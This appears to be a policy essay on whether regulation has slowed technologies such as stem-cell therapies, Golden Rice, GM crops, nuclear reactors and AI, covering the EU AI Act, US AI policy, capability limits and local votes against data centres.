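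Many more are in trials. *Pluripotent stem-cell-derived therapies in clinical trial* (2025) counted 116 trials of 83 products at the end of 2024, with just over 1,200 patients treated, or about ten per trial. Mah, a researcher at a German biomedical institute, reported 182 clinical studies as of October 2025, from a registry that may count them differently. One of the most promising treatments is zimislecel, which gives people with type 1 diabetes new insulin-producing cells. Ten of the first twelve patients to get the full dose no longer needed insulin after a year, according to Fierce Biotech's *Vertex's remaining islet cell therapy reduces dangerously low blood sugar levels*, though they had to take drugs that suppress the immune system. Its developer, Vertex, hoped to apply for approval in 2026. In November, Vertex (2026) still listed its treatments for type 1 diabetes as investigational.

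Biology explains most of this wait. Japan never had the American limits and its government backed Yamanaka's work, yet nineteen years passed between the first human iPS cells and the first conditional approvals. Researchers had to learn how to make one kind of cell in large numbers without leaving any unchanged stem cells that could grow into tumors. Britain and Israel allowed embryonic research throughout and have no approved treatment either. In the United States, the FDA cleared Geron's trial of an embryonic cell treatment in January 2009, before the funding limits ended, and Geron stopped it less than three years later to save money. The limits may have delayed treatments by a year, but a much longer delay seems unlikely.

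### Golden Rice

Genetically modified rice fared much worse. Ordinary rice grains contain no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who worked in Switzerland and Germany, added genes that make the grain produce it and turn yellow. They first succeeded in 1999 and published their result in 2000, according to *Golden Rice*, a history from Arizona State University. They gave the technology away for humanitarian use. Lack of vitamin A blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months, according to World Health Organization figures in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*.

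The first version of golden rice contained too little beta-carotene to help much. In 2005 scientists at the seed company Syngenta replaced a daffodil gene with one from maize and got up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to put the new genes into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world* (2016) reported that these varieties still yielded less than ordinary rice.

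Supporters blamed activists for the delay and for the deaths of millions of children. The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe* recounts Greenpeace's reply that its campaign was not what kept the rice off the market. The poor yields support Greenpeace's claim for the years up to 2016, but regulation also slowed the breeding. Regulators approve one particular insertion of genes at one place in the plant's DNA, so developers choose an insertion early and carry it through years of tests. The first one chosen for the Philippines yielded badly, and the breeders had to start again with another. Activists also destroyed a test field in 2013.

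The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to approve it for planting. Farmers at 17 sites harvested more than 100 tons in late 2022, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023), and the government wanted the crop to supply a tenth of the country's rice by 2027. Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified nutrient rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023) gives an official target of 500,000 hectares by 2028.

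On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the permit to plant the rice, according to PhilRice (2024), the public institute that developed it with international partners. Fourteen opponents, including Greenpeace, had asked for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy that protects the right to a healthy environment. The judges cited conflicting scientific views and possible "severe" threats to people and nature, although food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had found the rice safe to eat. PhilRice has since appealed to the Supreme Court.

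In December 2025, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the ruling and that the ban remained in force. Government projects to support the rice had also stopped. In June 2026, the farmers' network MASIPAG said that Supreme Court rulings had exposed flaws in the country's biosafety rules, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*. MASIPAG may have meant the court's 2023 decision to hear the case.

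The ban covers only some modified crops. In May, the same Philippine regulator allowed farmers to plant another of PhilRice's modified rices, which contains extra iron and zinc (ISAAA, *Philippines Approves Commercial Propagation of High Iron and Zinc Rice*, 2026). MASIPAG wants the government to suspend that permit too.

The Golden Rice paper was published more than 26 years ago, and the ban has been in place for about a tenth of that time. But the ban may now be the main remaining obstacle to getting the rice to Filipino children who lack vitamin A.

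### Soya and maize

Genetically modified soya and maize spread fast. In 1996, American farmers began planting soya that survives weedkiller. It covered 17 percent of the country's soya fields in 1997, 68 percent in 2001 and 94 percent in 2014, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Kurzweil's remark that most American crops were already modified in 2005 was true of soya, cotton and, narrowly, maize, but not of wheat. The seed company Monsanto had stopped trying to develop modified wheat in 2004 because farmers feared losing foreign customers.

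Modified maize also did well in the Philippines, under the same government that licensed Golden Rice. The planted area grew from 10,769 hectares in the early 2000s to 741,000 in February 2025. Maize farmers see a benefit because insects destroy less of their crop. Golden Rice doesn't give farmers a larger harvest, and its benefit goes to the children who eat it.

Seed companies also had good reason to pay for approval. A 2011 industry survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a new modified trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory tests and paperwork. If a company earned only $5 an acre on 50 million acres of soya, it would collect $250 million a year and recover the cost in about seven months, whereas a donated rice earns its owners nothing.

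Private gain is only part of the explanation, because a crop is much harder to ban once many farmers grow it. The Manila court also stopped an eggplant that produces its own protection against insects, which should help farmers as much as the maize does. The eggplant had received its permit only in 2022, so few farmers depended on it, whereas the maize covered hundreds of thousands of hectares. Bangladesh has allowed farmers to grow similar eggplants since 2014, so the technology advanced there while Filipino farmers waited.

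### Europe and gene-edited plants

Genetically modified crops have been slower to reach farmers in Europe. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "even Europe" was beginning to approve modified foods, and the European Union imports a lot of modified soya for animal feed. But its farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that a 2001 EU law on genetically modified organisms also covered newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. Breeders who used these methods therefore needed the same risk assessment and authorisation as for a crop with bacterial genes, even if the same mutation could have arisen naturally.

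The EU has now changed the law, but slowly. The European Commission proposed new rules in July 2023, and the European Parliament and member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling.

The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories of plants under a new EU law. Category 1 covers plants with changes that could also have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Once authorities have verified this, they will treat the plant like any other, though seed bags must carry a label. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label on the food. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* adds that category 1 excludes plants that tolerate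 weedkillers or produce insecticides, and that national governments may still ban growing category 2 plants. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents the law as a way to make European farmers more competitive and less dependent on imports.

The law delayed European farmers' access to edited plants, but farmers outside the EU could already buy some during those ten years. Many European farmers would not have found a useful edited variety on sale in 2018 even if the law had allowed it.

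### How long reactors take and what they cost

Nuclear power is the critics' strongest example because the whole world produces less of it than people once expected. Reactors supplied about 17.5 percent of the world's electricity in 1996 but only about 9 percent in 2024, according to the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*. Computer chips have had no comparable decline.

The reactors below show how construction times changed. The dates, from the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor database, run from the start of construction to the first power sent to the grid.

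| Country | Early reactor | Later reactor | Recent reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Point Beach 1, 1967–1970 (3 years) | Vogtle 1, 1976–1987 (11 years) | Vogtle 3, 2013–2023 (10 years) |
| France | Fessenheim 1, 1971–1977 (6 years) | Chooz B1, 1984–1996 (13 years) | Flamanville 3, 2007–2024 (17 years) |
| South Korea | Kori 1, 1972–1977 (5 years) | Hanbit 3, 1989–1994 (5 years) | Shin-Hanul 1, 2012–2022 (10 years) |

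These figures are for single reactors, not averages. Point Beach was built unusually quickly, and Chooz B1 and Flamanville 3 were each the first French reactor of a new design. But construction times clearly rose in all three countries, even in South Korea, where builders kept them to about five years for two decades.

Nuclear construction costs rose fastest in the United States. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) gives average costs for 75 plants, grouped by the year construction began. In 2006 dollars and excluding interest, plants begun in 1966 and 1967 cost $1,279 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $2,889 for those begun in 1970 and 1971 and $4,817 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. On average, the owners of the 75 plants had expected to pay about a third of what they did. The two newest reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost more than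 $30 billion including interest, or over $13,000 per kilowatt, about twice the original estimate.

French costs grew more slowly until recently. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reported in 2012 that the cost per megawatt had risen from 1.07 million euros at Fessenheim to 2.06 million at Chooz, in 2010 euros. Flamanville 3 cost about 8 million euros per megawatt, excluding interest, according to the builder's figures. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) reported in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that South Korean costs fell by about half between the first reactors and those begun in 2008. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the Korean figures had not been independently audited and that excluding interest hides the cost of slow construction.

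### Was regulation to blame?

The physicist Bernard Cohen criticized American regulators in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) for repeatedly tightening the rules on nuclear plants and seldom loosening them, which he called ratcheting. By his account, new requirements between the early and late 1970s increased the steel in a plant of the same output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Many rules also applied to reactors already under construction, so workers had to tear out and reinstall finished parts. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, regulators ordered many more changes.

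Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up about 72 percent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Bad management could explain this, but so could new safety rules, which create work for engineers and supervisors. Their effects cannot be fully separated using the accounts.

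Recent projects suffered from more basic mistakes. The builders at Vogtle started before they had finished the detailed design, and a factory delivered large prefabricated sections late and with defects. The reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. At Flamanville, the state-controlled utility EDF had promised especially strong welds on some steam pipes but did not pass the requirement on to its contractors. In 2019 the French regulator held EDF to its own standard and made it repair the welds, which took years.

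Interest then makes any delay more expensive, whoever causes it. If a builder spends money evenly over T years and pays interest at rate r, the debt on opening day is the construction cost multiplied by

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At 8 percent interest, this factor is 1.28 for a six-year project and 1.68 for a twelve-year one. Doubling the construction time therefore raises the final bill by about 31 percent, even if the builder does no extra work.

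Weak demand explains much of the rest of the decline in reactor building. American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterward. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only a handful in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. With fewer orders, builders lost the chance to repeat a design and keep experienced crews together.

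Differences between countries suggest that regulation alone does not explain rising reactor costs. South Korea imported its early reactors and many of its safety standards, chiefly from the United States, but its costs apparently fell as one state utility built the same designs repeatedly. France also had a single state builder, and far fewer court challenges than the United States, but its costs doubled before Flamanville. Regulation probably explains much of the American increase in the 1970s, when rules changed during construction. It explains much less of the problems at Vogtle, where the main licensing decision came before the worst delays.

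### Licensing reform since 2025

In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, to decide on applications for new ones within 18 months. He also told it to rewrite its rules by November 2026 and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation does some harm. Congress had already told the commission in 2024 to work more efficiently.

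Reviews have become faster. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, applied in March 2024 to build a reactor in Wyoming that is cooled by liquid sodium. The commission's staff finished their safety review in December 2025, about eight months ahead of their original schedule.

Vogtle's owners applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it 47 months later, in February 2012. The first new reactor sent power to the grid in 2023, about 15 years after the application. An 18-month limit on the review would have saved 29 months and made the whole process about 1.2 times as fast, provided the builders were ready to start. Simpler requirements for the reactor itself could save more time, just as changing a drug trial can save more than speeding up the final review.

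Britain is trying something similar. A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported in November 2025 that the country had become the most expensive place in the world to build reactors. It recommended a single lead regulator.

Faster licensing is also a risk for the nuclear industry. Trump dismissed a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, and critics fear that the commission is losing its independence. If a hastily licensed reactor had a serious accident, governments might restrict the whole industry for much longer than the time saved by faster licensing.

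### When rules hold a technology back

Rules work best against something large that stays in one place. A reactor occupies its site for decades, so opponents can find it and a court can halt the work. Stem cell scientists could avoid restrictions by using a private laboratory or a partner abroad. Seeds are even easier to move. A Brazilian court blocked modified soya in 1998, but farmers in the south smuggled seed from Argentina and planted so much of it that the government legalised their harvest in 2003.

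The Brazilians took that risk because the soya made them money. Nobody had a similar reason to smuggle Golden Rice, since the families who would gain most are poor and the growers would earn nothing extra. A rule can therefore stop a very useful technology if the benefit goes to people who cannot pay for it or organise a campaign.

A technology is also easier to refuse when it has a close substitute. American utilities that gave up on reactors burned coal and later gas, so their customers still had electricity. The Philippine government can give children vitamin A capsules or fortified food, though many children don't get them. In 2020 there was no good substitute for a Covid-19 vaccine, and regulators cleared one within months.

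Once a rule exists, officials have little reason to remove it. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, point out that the public punishes an agency more for allowing something that causes visible harm than for blocking something useful. They cite an estimate that the growing stock of federal rules has slowed American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. The estimate comes from a model, and one of its creators co-wrote the paper, so it deserves some caution. If it is even half right, rules slow growth more as they accumulate, which weakens Kurzweil's argument that past trends already include the effect of slow institutions.

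Agreement among governments matters most for technologies that can move to another country. Nuclear power declined in the West without any such agreement, while China kept building reactors, usually in about six years each. Editing the genes of human embryos for pregnancy is easier to move, because it needs only a fertility clinic and a skilled scientist. Dozens of countries forbid it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The bans have held fairly well so far, but they are an imperfect test of agreement, because most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos screened instead.

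## Laws on AI and local votes on data centres

An AI model is a file, so anyone who has it can easily copy it across borders, but the data centre that trains it stays in one place. Europe has mostly regulated the models and the companies that use them, while American voters have turned against data centres.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and using software to infer people's emotions at work or school. High-risk uses are legal but must meet strict requirements, because a mistake could harm someone's health, job or rights. They include software that sorts job applications, marks exams, decides on loans or guides a surgical robot. Limited-risk systems, such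 as chatbots, mainly have to tell people that they are AI. Most AI falls into the lowest level and has no new duties.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and, before selling the system, show that it meets the requirements. Companies that make general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, the law presumes that it could cause large-scale harm, and its maker must also test it for serious dangers and report incidents. Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

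The dates below come from Legal 500, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged (fines possible since August 2026) |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, disclosing deepfakes | August 2026 | unchanged |
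| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and exams | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have applied. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in the technical standards that tell companies how to comply and in setting up the national authorities that should enforce the law. Companies would have had to meet requirements that had not yet been spelled out in detail, and the lawmakers concede that the burden was heavier than expected.

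The same law relaxed a duty to train staff in using AI and moved most rules for AI in machinery into a separate law on machines. But it also added the ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now inspect companies and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for as long as a violation continues.

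The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. The postponement may even encourage companies to launch systems sooner. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, so a company can avoid the new duties for a while by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Few AI products go long without a significant change, though, so the exemption may not last.

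### Has the Act delayed products in Europe?

European customers have had to wait for some AI products. Meta left Europe out of the 2025 release of its Llama 4 models, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp and Instagram had arrived in Europe 18 months later than in the United States, and Google's AI summaries of search results nine months later. Two consumer and privacy groups, BEUC and noyb, replied that developers should make products that protect their users in the first place.

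The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, which covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7 percent reached Britain late or not at all. The researchers used public sources to find the most likely cause of each of the 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively attributed 56 of them to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

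Britain is a useful comparison because its data protection law is much like the EU's. GovAI attributes the EU's larger number of delays to stricter enforcement and to regulators who took longer to explain how the law applied to language models. Delays became rarer over time, and there were none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, after the Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun. But the Commission could not fine the companies that provide these models until August 2026, so the data don't show whether the threat of fines would lead to more delays.

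Two later cases also seem to have causes other than the AI Act. Apple launched a new version of its assistant Siri in September without offering it on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes this to the Digital Markets Act, which requires the company to open its devices to rival assistants. Apple had offered to open them gradually over 18 months, and says the Commission refused. A Commission spokesman answered that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met European privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. Europeans can use the same assistant on a Mac, where the AI Act applies equally, so Apple's explanation is plausible at least as to which law is involved. China was also affected, but Britain was not, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first'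 AI upgrade to Siri*.

OpenAI launched an agent called Dots in September and extended it to Europe in December, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). Britain and Switzerland waited just as long, although the AI Act is not law in either country.

The Act has changed products more visibly than it has delayed them. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that Anthropic will put an invisible watermark in text written by future Claude models, and that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data. Both companies have large legal departments. Chaudhri and colleagues note that the fixed costs of compliance burden small firms and newcomers most, and GovAI's four companies include neither. This evidence would miss a European start-up that dropped a hiring tool because of the Act.

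### American states, Congress and the White House

The United States has no general law on AI, so the states have written their own. California's law of September 2025 requires the developers of the largest models to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but does not require them to get permission to train or release a model. New York adopted a similar law that December. Colorado went further in 2024 with duties for high-risk uses much like Europe's. Both Colorado and Europe postponed these duties before they applied.

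The technology industry and President Trump would rather have one national AI law than fifty different state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, describes a White House plan for Congress to override the state laws. The plan was still a proposal in July 2026. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, is a discussion draft of a federal law.

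The federal government has meanwhile relied on voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies submit their strongest models for government review up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the order closely resembles President Biden's mandatory scheme, which Trump revoked on taking office. The details of the review were confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to the president asking him to publish them.

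On 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name overstates the accord's content, because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These measures need not delay a model by more than a few weeks, because companies can prepare for an audit while they are still training the model.

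### Bans and limits on capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would target the step that Vinge's singularity depends on.

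OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, also want limits. On 30 November they proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a company could pass each level only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

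Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to pieces of words). If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and a model that predicted the words better would have a lower perplexity. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and for years models with lower perplexity have also tended to be more capable.

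Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks successfully. This can make a model much better at tasks such as programming without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more capable and possibly more dangerous. The two companies seem to agree more on whether to have limits than on how to measure them.

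### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah already has rules, on a small scale, that give an AI more freedom as evidence accumulates. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, which the company says is a first in the United States. Utah had previously let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines. Supervision of the Nolla Health pilot loosens in stages, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

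| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | reviews the AI's decisions afterward |
| after 500 | checks a sample every week |

The formula used for driverless cars can be used to estimate the possible risk after each stage. If none of the first 100 patients is harmed, the state can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3 percent. If none of the first 500 is harmed, that limit falls to 0.6 percent. This would be far too high for a drug that can kill, but the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A similar trial for blood thinners would need many thousands of patients before a doctor could safely stop checking each prescription.

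The pilot gives Utah data from real use, which Washington, D.C., does not get under its ban on driverless taxis. If the AI prescribes badly, the first doctor will probably notice before a patient is hurt.

### The economic case for going slowly

Whether staged permission is worth the delay depends on how people learn about a danger and whether they can undo it. Suppose full use of a new technology has an 80 percent chance of bringing society a benefit of 100 a year and a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 300 a year. Nobody knows which until it has been in use for a year, and nobody can withdraw it afterward. Using it fully from the start has an expected net benefit of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 a year, or 200 over ten years.

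Starting at one tenth of full scale works much better. The first year brings only 2. If the technology proves good, society expands it and gains 100 in each of the other nine years, which adds 720 when weighted by the 80 percent chance of that outcome. If it proves harmful, society is stuck with a tenth of the harm, which subtracts 54. The total is 668. The case for caution depends on the harm being irreversible. If society could switch off a harmful technology at once, full use from the start would bring 740, and a slow start would only delay the gains.

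A company that receives all of the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm expects 740 from full use at once and 722 from starting small. It will therefore want to go ahead immediately, even though society would do far better by waiting.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model this problem in a general form. People learn about a technology by using it more widely ("learning by doing") and as time passes ("learning by waiting"), since some side effects take years to appear. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, cares too little about the harm or too much about the gains, and cannot reduce its use of the technology once it has expanded. Under these assumptions, the policy with the highest guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows, is an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far use may grow in each period and adjusts the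 cap as evidence comes in.

The proof considers a company that goes more slowly than the limit allows. Going slowly gives up profit, so the company must expect to learn something that could make it want to stop. Since society has even more to lose from a harmful technology, the company's caution helps society too, and the regulator does not need to know the reason for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with such a guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would still want to keep later. A threat of huge future taxes, for example, might work only as long as companies believed it.

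Utah's pilot works much like an adaptive speed limit, and the limits proposed by Altman and Brockman would apply one to capability. But the model assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has spread, an assumption Kaplan doubts in the case of perplexity. The model also includes only one company and one regulator. If a competitor abroad ignores the limit, the harm may come anyway, and the country that waited will have given up the benefits. Delaying a good technology also harms people, as the estimates for driverless cars showed.

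### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. Most went against the industry, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

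A lost vote stops a project in one town, and the developer can look elsewhere. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so 41 measures do not block data centres nationwide. But a large data centre needs a strong grid connection and usually plenty of water, and far fewer places have both and are willing to host one.

Getting electricity to a data centre generally takes longer than getting permission to build it. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that a data centre takes two to three years to build, and a new transmission line in a rich country four to eight. New power plants also wait for grid connections. The typical American plant that opened in 2023 did so nearly five years after its developer requested a connection, according to *Queued Up* (2024) by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than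 anywhere else in the world, the utility Dominion told developers in 2024 that the largest new sites might wait up to seven years for power.

Since a developer can put up the building while waiting for power, the opening date depends on whichever takes longer:

time to open = the larger of (permits + construction) and (time to get power)

If permits take six months and construction then takes eighteen, while the grid connection takes four years, the data centre opens after four years, and abolishing the permits would not make it open sooner. If the company brings its own generators and has power within a year, the data centre opens after two years, and without the permits it would open six months sooner.

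In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI took only 122 days to install 100,000 AI chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It powered many of them with gas turbines brought in on trailers. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the first ones started, and environmental groups said that running turbines before then was illegal. Other developers use fuel cells or batteries, buy sites that already have a grid connection, or build abroad.

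Another option is to use less power when the grid is busiest. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that American grids could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly consumption at peak times. That is equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours a year. Doing so would be easy for a company training a model, because training can be paused and resumed, but harder for one that answers customers' questions around the clock.

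Long waits for equipment limit these methods. By 2025 buyers of large gas turbines were waiting several years for delivery, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks. Turbines beside a data centre also cause the air pollution that voters complain about, so the fastest way to get power without a grid connection may lead to more local votes against data centres.

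A late opening matters because the companies need much more computing power each year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, if a company relies on a new data centre for all its growth in computing power and the centre opens six months late, the company will have about half the computing power it had planned to have by then.

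### No measurable effect?

Kurzweil's claim that regulation has no measurable effect still seems to be true for the capability of the best AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into a single scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, the month after the AI Act came into force. *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend. Later that month, Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

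This is weaker support for Kurzweil than it looks. At 14 points a year, a rule that delayed every leading model by a month would lower the best score on any date by just over one point, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases. Few governments have also tried to slow capability. The AI Act requires developers to document and test their strongest models, the American review before release is voluntary, and the Sanders and Casar bill has not passed. The index shows that light rules have not had a large effect, but it is not evidence of what a ban would do.

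The effect on use is easier to measure. GovAI found one clear case in which Europeans had to wait for the world's best model. Claude 3 Opus reached them as an app 71 days late in 2024, although software developers could use it immediately. The British never had to wait for the best model. The law has usually not delayed software for Europeans, and when it has, the delay has mostly been between a few weeks and a year and a half. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to RTTNews, or about one person in seven.

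Older laws have a larger effect where they reserve a task for a licensed human. Nolla's software could presumably recommend the same acne cream in Ohio, but only Utah allows it to issue the prescription on its own. Chaudhri and colleagues give a similar example from the railways, where regulations slowed the adoption of automated track inspection even though it had proved safer and more efficient. These rules hold AI back even though nobody wrote them with AI in mind. Kurzweil's claim is wrong about the use of AI in medicine, law and transport.

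### Arms control or nuclear energy?

Rules could become much stricter as AI grows more powerful. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) take seriously the possibility that regulation could prevent explosive growth, in which world output grows by about 30 percent a year or more. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power, which governments can find and restrict. Governments could also forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to deprive developers of training data.

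They nevertheless expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. A country that gave up reactors lost fairly little because it could burn coal instead, but one that gave up advanced AI might lose an enormous increase in output and fall behind its enemies militarily. It therefore has the same kind of reason to cheat as a country that wants nuclear weapons. Arms control has worked imperfectly, and several countries have built nuclear weapons despite it.

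Enforcement would also get harder each year. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from image recognition that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. If that held for AI in general, a model that needs 10²⁷ calculations today would need only a thousandth as many in about seven and a half to thirteen years. The human brain runs on very little energy and learns from very little data, which suggests that the computing needed could fall much further. Computing also gets cheaper. A government that began by inspecting a few giant data centres would eventually have to inspect ordinary ones too.

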